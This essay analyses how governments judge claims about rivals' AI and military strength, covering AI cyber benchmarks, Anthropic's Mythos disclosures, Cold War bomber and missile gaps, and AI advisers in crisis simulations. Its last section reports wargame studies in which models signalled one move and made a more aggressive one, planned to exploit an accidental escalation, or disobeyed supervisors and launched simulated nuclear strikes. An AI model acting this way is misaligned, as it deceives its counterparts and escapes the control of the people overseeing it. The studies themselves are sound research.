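All these estimates rest on models that outsiders could obtain or that developers let them test. The true gap may be larger or smaller, depending on how long each side keeps its best models private. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model six months after an American company released one of equal ability. If the American company had used its model privately for four months before release, and the Chinese company for one, the real gap is nine months. If those periods were reversed, the gap is three months.

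Military and intelligence systems are even harder to judge because rivals can't download and test them. An army could have improved an open-weight model with secret data and tools, or built an unrelated system for guiding drones or sorting radar images, whose abilities a rival can't infer from a mathematics score. The number of copies a country can run also matters, since a mediocre hacking system that attacks 100,000 targets at once may do more damage than an excellent one that attacks ten.

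Outside tests therefore establish a rival's minimum capability. If Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network, China has at least that ability. The receiver has to look elsewhere for signs of greater ability, for example at chips that nobody can account for, recruitment by military institutes, or attacks that no known model could have carried out.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

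A true claim can still mislead most of the people who hear it. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The following month, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators mistook the figure for everything the company had spent to catch up with its American rivals.

DeepSeek calculated a training cost of about $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for about 2.79 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. This covered the main training run, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and the final stage of training. DeepSeek's report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because the calculation is based on rented chips, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips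 for the main run, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

An outsider can roughly check the number of chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. Spread over the 2.66 million chip-hours of the main run, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do. Outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens, but anyone can confirm the size of the model from the published parameters.

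The $5.6 million figure is a fair guide to what the final run would cost a company that already had the chips, the data and a working design, which helps in estimating how many others could copy the result, but a poor one to what DeepSeek spent on finding the design or would have to spend on the next one. People who used the figure to argue that American limits on chip exports had failed were answering a question the report did not address, as were people who accused DeepSeek of lying because its total costs must have been higher.

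### Did China match Mythos?

The Journal's article of late June 2026 was headlined "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race", but its opening sentence claimed only that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in "some cybersecurity scenarios". Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* quotes the article at length. The main evidence concerned GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released earlier that month. Security researchers told the Journal that the model could match the latest American ones at finding bugs but lagged behind in other tasks. It had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in some tests by the security company Semgrep. Unnamed researchers said that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could both match Mythos at finding bugs if given further instructions.

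Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well models find one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user's private data to anyone who changes the identification number in a request. Each model received an F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. A model would get that score if it flagged 20 places in a program with 21 such flaws and was right about 8 of them, since 2 × 8 ÷ (20 + 21) is 39%. In Semgrep's table, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 28% with recent versions of Opus and 37% with an older one.

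Semgrep did not test Mythos, despite the title of its write-up. It also warned that it had used "one task, one dataset, one run". The software around a model mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in OpenAI's own programming tool and 61% in Semgrep's product, which directs the model to the parts of a program worth examining. Semgrep sells that product, but it presented the GLM-5.2 result as a surprise. Nothing in its account supports the Journal's headline. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) mentions a second evaluation, by the security company Graphistry, which also found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models.

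Mowshowitz accepts that GLM-5.2 can match Mythos in some scenarios, which he calls the easy ones. He thinks many models can identify a flaw if someone points them to the right section of code and gives them enough resources. He says Mythos is special because it finds flaws by itself, in large numbers, and links several of them into a working attack. He argues that neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.8 can do this at anything like the same level of difficulty, though his post contains no tests of its own.

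CAISI's report in July supplied some. It ran GLM-5.2 and several American models on the benchmark of Chrome flaws, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a flaw it has been given:

| Model | Share of attack milestones reached |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both did worse than GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's test but nearly twice as well here, so success at spotting one kind of flaw is little evidence of being able to build attacks. Suppose the official had started with a 20% chance that China had matched Mythos at the more dangerous skill. Semgrep's result should hardly have changed that estimate. CAISI's result should then have lowered it to about 2%, assuming the result was ten times more likely if the claim was false than if it was true.

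The headline was wrong about the ability that made Mythos alarming. But the benchmark gives the model the flaw's location, so it does not test Mowshowitz's claim that Mythos is much better at searching unaided. He also wrote that the gap had clearly grown between DeepSeek's R1 and GLM-5.2. AISI's July study found that the cyber gap was narrower than for most of 2025, but the study included GLM-5.2, while his claim covered only the period before it.

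### Common mistakes

An analyst who knows one country's AI industry well may assume that another country's works the same way. American developers have delayed models because tests found dangerous abilities, so an American analyst might take any delay in Beijing as a sign of a dangerous model. But by November 2026, Z.ai had pushed back its release schedule because it could get fewer advanced chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake by assuming that an American company that says it lacks computing power must be short of chips because of a government restriction. Analysts can guard against this mistake by listing several explanations for what the rival did, including some that would make no sense at home.

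Another mistake is to treat a benchmark score as a capability that a military has in the field. The network that Kimi K3 took over in one of ten attempts had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A military unit would also need a way into the real network, people to choose targets, and somewhere to run the model without revealing itself. A score can also understate what a military could do, because skilled operators with good software may get far more out of a model than a test does, as when Semgrep's product tripled GPT-5.5's score.

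People also mistake a company's claim for its government's. When 360 compared its tool to Mythos, the Chinese government had not announced a cyber weapon, and the officials who would use one may have known no more about the tool than the Journal's readers did. An American who treated 360's comparison as a threat from the Chinese state would have been responding to a sales pitch. Signs that a government stands behind a company's claim include officials repeating it to foreign counterparts and the armed forces buying the product.

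The last mistake is to dismiss a claim because its author profits from it. In the example above, the company wants to sell its tool, so it would make the claim 60% of the time even if the claim were false. The claim is therefore weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate from 20% to 27%. It would count against the tool only if companies without a good tool made such claims more often than companies with one.

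Z.ai, which had a strong commercial reason to promote its model, reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* then found that, on Semgrep's own test, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 for a seventh of the price, but not as well as the best American models of the time. An official who believed Z.ai completely would have thought that China had caught up, but one who ignored the company would have missed a real improvement in a model that anyone, including a criminal, would soon be able to download.

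## Judging a show of strength

A sender stages a show of strength, such as a parade, a missile launch or a film of a drone attack, to make a rival believe in a capability. The rival sees only what the sender chose to show, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it as often as they like. A show of strength is usually better evidence than an announcement, because something has to work or at least exist, but it often proves less than the audience thinks.

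### What a demonstration can prove

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that because military strength is hard to gauge, a state may have to demonstrate a capability before enemies fear it or allies rely on it. He says scholars have neglected this subject, typically assuming that states hide their capabilities, show them off for prestige, or use them to signal resolve. His opening example is the bridge that Julius Caesar's army built across the Rhine. By Caesar's own account, the army finished it in ten days, spent 18 days on the German side, then went home and tore it down, having shown the Germans that the river would not protect them.

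They had not learned whether Caesar could build a bridge while an army on the far bank attacked his engineers. A successful demonstration proves that something worked once, under the conditions of that day. It leaves four questions open:

1. **Numbers.** How many does the sender have? A parade shows the vehicles that drove past, and perhaps some of them twice.
2. **Reliability.** How often does it work? The audience rarely hears about the attempts that failed.
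3. **Readiness.** Could the sender use it tomorrow? A prototype with a hand-picked crew may be years from regular service.
4. **Resistance.** Would it work against an enemy that was trying to stop it?

Reliability is especially easy to misjudge if the sender chooses what to publish. Suppose a drone swarm completes its task on only 20% of flights. If the army films ten flights and releases the best, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one success to show. A swarm that works 90% of the time would almost certainly produce a good film too, so the film barely helps a rival tell the two swarms apart. If the army must make a single attempt in front of foreign officers, the better swarm is 4.5 times as likely to succeed. NDU Press (2021) mentions displays through parades and the press, as well as demonstrations to defence attachés, as ways to make a capability credible. A demonstration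 is much stronger evidence than a display if the attachés choose the time.

Wars also reveal capabilities, and a state controls a war far less than it controls a parade. After the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, Montgomery warned in War on the Rocks that optimists may underestimate how much past operations affect what others expect of an army. Fighting provides evidence about readiness and resistance that a parade can't, although an army that lost one kind of war may be good at another.

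### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union showed a single new four-engine jet bomber, which the West called the Bison, at its May Day parade in 1954. American analysts expected mass production to begin only in the third quarter of 1955, but in April 1955 Western observers saw as many as ten Bisons flying together in rehearsals for that year's parade. The briefing in the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955) concluded that the Soviet programme was "substantially more advanced" than the United States had estimated. Rain cancelled the parade, but photographs from the rehearsals had accounted for at least 13 Bisons, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955).

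The Soviets flew the Bisons again on Aviation Day in July. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, apparently the same ten aircraft flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that there seemed to be at least 20. Because some of an air force's planes are always under repair, analysts assumed the total might be as high as 40. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) describes this sort of display as a cheap way to deter an enemy.

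The trick probably mattered less than the story suggests, because American analysts had begun to raise their estimates in April, before the Aviation Day display. According to the CIA's history, the ten aircraft were also probably all the Bisons in existence, which is hard to reconcile with the 13 in the spring photographs.

The analysts' larger mistake was their forecast of how many bombers the Soviets would build. A 1954 estimate had projected about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 a new estimate projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a turboprop bomber first shown in 1955, in service by that date, though it estimated that the Soviets had only about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of 1956. The other 625 came from a judgement about what Soviet leaders would want. The analysts reasoned that Moscow would feel obliged to threaten American nuclear forces and would have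 to rely mainly on bombers to do it. They admitted that their evidence was incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary", and that the Soviets might decide to concentrate on missiles.

The Soviets did that. They apparently never considered the Bison satisfactory and built fewer than 100, while about 100 Bears served throughout the Cold War. In July 1956, the first American U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bisons, although the US Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. By 1958, the American forecasts were close to reality.

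The ten aircraft over Moscow were real, but the analysts wrongly assumed that a country that had built ten would build hundreds. A government that sees a rival's AI agent break into one network can make the same mistake by assuming that the rival is preparing to run thousands of such agents.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, proving it had a powerful rocket. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then made claims about missile numbers that no launch could prove. He boasted that the country was making missiles "like sausages from a machine", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. In December 1958 he told the visiting American senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a rocket with a 9,000-mile range but nowhere to test it. He then circled Minneapolis on a map, saying this was so he would not forget to spare it.

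American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles rose steeply after Sputnik, then collapsed:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
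| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The first two forecasts are from Military Wiki, which links the growing numbers to Khrushchev's boasts. The timing makes this plausible, but Sputnik would have alarmed the analysts even if he had said nothing. Leading Democrats also reinforced his claims by accepting the missile gap as real and blaming the Eisenhower administration for it.

Two changes in method helped American analysts get closer to the truth. CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) explains that in late 1959 they began to treat the number of launchers as more important than the number of missiles. An army can fire only the missiles it has launchers for, however quickly its factories produce them. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the number of launchers is the number of chips available to run copies of a model. The analysts also began looking for the launchers themselves. According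 to a Department of Defense history, a small working group concluded in April 1960 that it knew of only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The existing forecast was for 35 missiles on launchers by that summer.

It took more than a year of further reconnaissance, including the first satellite photographs, to settle the matter. Early in September 1961, American estimates still ran from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a document published by the State Department. Later that month, the estimate reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number at 10 to 25. American analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where such missiles were most likely to be, so they allowed for a few sites they had missed.

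Air Force intelligence disagreed. It put the number at about 50 in mid-1961 and expected about 250 by mid-1963, partly because the first Soviet missile had been available early and had performed so well in tests. The other agencies agreed that the missile was powerful and reliable, but thought it was too cumbersome to deploy widely. They believed Moscow had decided around 1958 to build only a few while it developed a better one. The test record was consistent with both views, so the dispute could be settled only by counting the sites.

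Khrushchev was not bluffing about everything. The September estimate also found 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. An official who dismissed all Soviet claims once the missile gap had disappeared would have been seriously wrong about these missiles.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It still published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

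In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's evidence that Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines over the internet. Engineers without security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

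Stories like these prove only that something worked once. Carlini and colleagues also ran comparisons, which are more informative. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. These flaws were already fixed in Firefox, so the test measured the ability to exploit known weaknesses, not the ability to find new ones.

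They also reported how often the model failed, which observers can't learn from a parade. In one test, Mythos made a single attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and took full control of ten targets, or about one for every 700 attempts. A film of only those ten successes would have given a very different impression. Still, a success rate of one in 700 may be enough for an attacker who needs only one way in.

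Costs can mislead in the same way. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. A rival estimating the cost of such attacks should start from the larger number.

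Anthropic withheld almost everything that an outsider would have needed to check the main claim. The public could not use the model, and Carlini and colleagues gave no details of the more than 99% of flaws that still lacked a fix. They explained that publishing those details would have helped criminals, but conceded that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". The count of severe flaws was also partly an extrapolation. Outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic assumed that they would agree at a similar rate on the remaining reports, and so expected over a thousand more critical flaws.

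Anthropic also had a commercial interest in being believed. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, through which Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other organisations would use the model to protect important software. The model's ability to attack every major operating system is persuasive advertising for a company that sells defences. By August the model's successor, Mythos 5, was available in Anthropic's security product, Claude Security, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

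This does not show that the stated reason was false. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had been most worried that Mythos could combine several flaws into a complete attack. According to the August announcement, the limited release had given defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. A company with a dangerous model and a security product to sell would probably have behaved much like one that cared only about sales, so its behaviour reveals little about its motives.

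### Committing to evidence without showing it

To let others check its claims later, Anthropic used hash commitments, short published codes that fix a secret document now and let anyone check it once it is released. The procedure works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw, or a program that exploits it.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public formula for calculating a hash. There is no known practical way to recover the document from this short code or to write a second document with the same code.
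3. It publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. It reports the flaw to the people who maintain the software, so that they can fix it.
5. It publishes the document. In April it promised to do this no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.
6. Anyone can now run the document through SHA-3 and check that it produces the code from step 3.

One of the April codes begins b63304b2 and stands for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines. Until Anthropic publishes the document, an outsider cannot tell the code apart from that of a shopping list. (If a secret document is short and predictable, outsiders can try to guess it and compare codes, so a careful sender adds random text.)

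Once the document is public, the code proves that the document existed, word for word, when outsiders first saw the code. The code doesn't prove that the document is true, so someone has to try the attack on the old version of the software to check that. Even if the attack works, a team of human experts could have found the flaw and credited it to a model.

A bluffer could also commit to many documents and later open only those that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by listing every commitment in the ledger on its disclosure dashboard and marking withdrawn entries instead of removing them. A receiver should therefore consider the entries that stay closed as well as those that are opened.

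The ledger alone does not prove its dates. Anthropic (2026) states on the dashboard that each "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. A receiver that wants proof can save copies of the ledger regularly to see for itself when each code appeared.

A government could use the same method for a secret weapon. It might publish the code for a test report now and release the report in five years, when the weapon no longer depends on surprise. That could help it build a reputation for honesty, but the rival would learn nothing from the code before the report's release.

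### What the ledger shows so far

On 2 November 2026 the dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629.

These figures are not equally reliable. Anthropic engages the reviewing firms. It sends them the findings that look most serious first, so the remaining 31,590 may include a larger share of false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws it reported had gone straight to maintainers without an outside review. The 629 fixes are the best evidence, because a busy maintainer who doesn't work for Anthropic is unlikely to fix a flaw that isn't there. Only about an eighth of the reported flaws have been fixed, mostly because people write fixes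 slowly. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a lagging one.

By November, outsiders could be confident that Anthropic's models had found hundreds of real flaws, and probably thousands. The published entries include a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and one in FreeBSD that lets a stranger run code on the machine remotely. This rules out the most dismissive reading of the April announcement, that the thousands of flaws were mostly invented.

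The dashboard isn't enough to confirm everything Anthropic said. It covers all of the company's models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws Mythos found. It also covers only open-source software, so outsiders can't use it to confirm that Mythos broke Windows or any other closed program. And a fixed flaw is little evidence that the model could have used it in an attack, the ability that worried Cheng and colleagues most.

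### Independent tests of Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos directly by having it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the same test it later gave Kimi K3. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, which means about 18 in the seven that failed. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

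AISI's test is much better evidence than the April announcement because AISI built the network, chose the number of attempts, published the failures and had nothing to sell. The test also gives a rough estimate of reliability. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The increase from three to six could be luck, because the newer version would come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time even if the two were equally good. The improvement is more convincing because the newer version also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before, including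 the earlier Mythos, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

Sceptics' main objection was that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* lists this among its key points. Tom Quinn, a technology journalist, wrote that the matter was unsettled because AISI could not say whether Mythos could do much against a well-defended system. He also thought the model was better at isolated tasks than at long chains of them.

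The second half of Quinn's criticism was out of date within about a month, when the newer version was completing the whole chain more often than not. The first half still holds for these tests. AISI responded by starting to build harder exercises with active defences, which suggests it took the objection seriously. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can penetrate a working company, but those agents ran on OpenAI's models and attacked in large numbers, so it is weak evidence of how Mythos alone would do against a prepared opponent.

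### Did withholding the model make the claim more believable?

A company that turns away customers for its best model gives up less income if the model is weak. Turning them away is therefore a less costly signal than it looks, and weaker evidence that the company believes the model is dangerous.

Suppose a model as capable as Anthropic claimed would earn 100 units from general sales in its first few months, and a mediocre one would earn 10. Suppose also that declaring either model too dangerous to sell would bring its developer publicity worth 30. An honest company with the capable model would lose 70 by withholding it, while a bluffer with the mediocre one would gain 20. A costly signal is supposed to be harder for a bluffer to send than for an honest company, but here it is easier.

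Anthropic's other steps were more persuasive than withholding the model, because they gave others the means to expose a bluff. It let the Glasswing partners use the model, including Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI. It let a government institute test the model and report the failures. It also published codes that it would have to open within months, or others would see that it hadn't. If the bluffer in the example would lose 60 units by being exposed, it would end up 40 worse off and would do better to keep quiet. Withholding the model by itself made the claim harder to check, and so slightly less believable, but the other steps more than made up for that.

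They did so mainly for people who trusted the witnesses. All the Glasswing partners that Anthropic named in its announcement are American organisations, and AISI belongs to a close American ally. An official in Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether they were all helping to advertise an American lead. He could have learned more from the fixes, because Chinese programmers can download the old and new versions of an open-source program, see what changed and try the attack themselves. This evidence requires no trust in Anthropic, but it accumulates slowly. In April there was hardly any, since maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws.

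Some in China clearly took the claim seriously before most of this evidence existed. In June, 360 advertised its bug-finding tool by comparing it to Mythos, so it must have expected the comparison to impress customers. The advertisement is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believed.

A government deciding how to react in April would have been wrong to wait for complete proof. Anthropic's claim was specific, and several independent parties would soon be able to refute it if it was false. Fixing known flaws faster made sense even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Preparing for the immediate collapse of the government's defended networks, however, would have gone beyond anything Anthropic or AISI had shown.

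### Uncrewed weapons on parade

Military displays of AI are harder to judge than either bombers or Mythos, because observers can't see what the software can do. At its parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China carried uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots past the stands on trucks. The Bisons had at least proved that they could fly, but a drone on a truck looks the same whether its software can hunt a submarine, follow a fixed route or do nothing.

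The parade therefore proved that China had built these vehicles, or convincing models of them, and wanted the world to know. It did not show how many there were beyond those on the trucks. Satellite photographs of factories and bases would give a better idea of the total, as they did in 1961, but they would not reveal changes in the software. Viewers could learn nothing about the vehicles' reliability, and little about their readiness except that the army was willing to be associated with them. Better signs of readiness would be units that train with the drones every week, orders for spare parts, and accidents.

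Resistance matters most for this kind of weapon, and it is also the easiest to hide. A film of 200 drones flying in formation may show machines making decisions together or just following a script, as they do at a firework display. The difference appears only when something goes wrong, so an exercise would be much more informative if the radio links failed, the target moved after launch and a third of the drones dropped out at random. A swarm that still finished its task would have to be adapting, while a scripted one would probably fly to the wrong place.

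Foreign intelligence services can sometimes watch such exercises from a distance, but a state has good reasons to hide them, because they would show an enemy which kinds of jamming work. A rival that has seen only the parade should assume that China can build the vehicles and is working on their autonomy. It should keep a wide range of estimates for how far that work has progressed, and allow for the possibility that the most capable systems were not in the parade.

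## When AI systems interpret the signals

News of a drone parade or an AI test may pass through several AI systems before it reaches a decision-maker. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and picks out possible targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also report that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. A smaller staff leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

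Maven deals with targets, but language models are beginning to handle text and plans. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that American security agencies have started using commercial models and that developers are building tools to help senior officials compare courses of action. The State Department encourages its employees to experiment with AI in diplomatic work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the person who decides may still depend on an AI-generated account of what the rival said.

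### How a message changes on the way

Suppose a government sends a rival this notice: "A company in our country will test AI agents on its own network from 3 to 5 March. We do not expect them to reach your systems. If they do, we will call you within two hours." On 4 March one of the agents does reach a server in the rival's country. Four AI tools might handle the notice and the intrusion like this (the example is invented):

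| Step | Output | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "They will not reach your systems." | The sender's uncertainty |
| Summary | "Country A promises that its AI agents will stay out of our systems." | The test, its dates and the promise to call |
| Warning | "Country A's agents have entered a server despite its promise. Probably hostile." | The possibility that a test went wrong |
| Advice | "Disconnect the network or retaliate in kind." | The option of waiting for the call |

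Each output follows fairly sensibly from the one before, but an official who reads only the last line cannot know that the sender had warned of exactly this problem.

Translation can also remove deliberate ambiguity. A government may write that it would view an attack on its power grid "with the utmost gravity" to avoid saying whether it would use force. A tool that translates this as "we will retaliate" turns it into an explicit threat. A summary might instead leave the sentence out because it contains no definite commitment. Translation can also change the tone, since a stock diplomatic phrase in one language may sound like an insult in another.

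Even an accurate warning tool can mislead if attacks are rare. Suppose the tool examines 10,000 incidents a year, five of which are real attacks, and flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless incidents. It will flag about five attacks and 100 harmless incidents, so fewer than one alert in 20 is real. If the next tool in the chain summarises an alert as "attack detected", the official will not see that it is probably a false alarm.

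### Models in simulated crises

Early experiments tested whether language models would escalate a conflict. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight nations over 14 simulated days, and Elbaum and Panter report that all five were prone to sudden escalation. Lamparth and colleagues found that same year that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

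*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) looks more closely at how models signal and how they read an opponent. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

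Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled in 72–75% of cases, and Gemini in half. Claude's average hid an important pattern:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Went further than its signal | Stopped short of its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Middle | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| High | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Claude was fairly honest when little was at stake and usually went further than it had announced when the stakes rose. Its opponents could see its past signals and actions but did not adjust. A government could make the same mistake if it asked an AI system how reliable a rival's statements were and received one overall percentage. The government should ask for separate figures for minor and serious matters.

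The models' forecasts were often accurate, but they failed badly when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini cited threats that GPT-5.2 had not carried out and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign.

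GPT-5.2 also misread Claude in an open-ended game. It attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to "poor self-calibration", when Claude's private reasoning showed a deliberate strategy. An AI adviser might make the same mistake about a human government, by assuming that a rival who behaves oddly has miscalculated.

Payne also built accidents into the game. An action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and models sometimes tried to take advantage of them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this impression. A government that relied on such an adviser might therefore keep quiet about an accident when an honest warning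 would calm its rival.

Threats rarely restrained the opponent. Payne could observe what followed 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

### The same question asked again

Benchmarks test models on many short questions, which makes it easier to see what changes their advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with over 66,000 questions, made by putting different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. In scenarios that also offered the option of threatening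 force, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly chose the threat.

The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a second benchmark in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They put 151 scenarios to eight newer models, varying the country and some of the wording. They asked every question five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

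In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions (42% for DeepSeek's model), a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two officials who asked the same model the same question could therefore get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

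Recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The United States was among the countries that models most often told to use force in the 2025 benchmark, but it had the lowest rate of nuclear recommendations in 2026. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions and models were different, but an official should not assume that a tendency found in one test will appear in another.

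Adding two sentences, one saying the country's survival was in danger and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. Five of the eight models showed no significant increase. An alarming summary at one step could therefore make some models' advice at the next step more aggressive, even if the original message had not changed.

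Language can have a larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares models' decisions in English and Japanese. In two scenarios, three Claude models launched nuclear weapons in 52 of 180 English runs but 5 of 180 Japanese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in either language. A ministry using one of the Claude models might get different advice if someone translated the file into English first.

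### What simulated play says about real governments

These experiments are good evidence that models can misread an opponent and give unstable advice, but weak evidence of how often a government using such models would make a serious mistake.

Payne's rules favoured aggression. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that never made a concession may simply have been playing well. Payne also told the models that one leader was unpredictable, and he based both countries loosely on the Cold War superpowers. He points out that the models kept their distinct styles whichever side they played. This suggests that the briefing did not determine everything, but it does not remove the effect of the scoring. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

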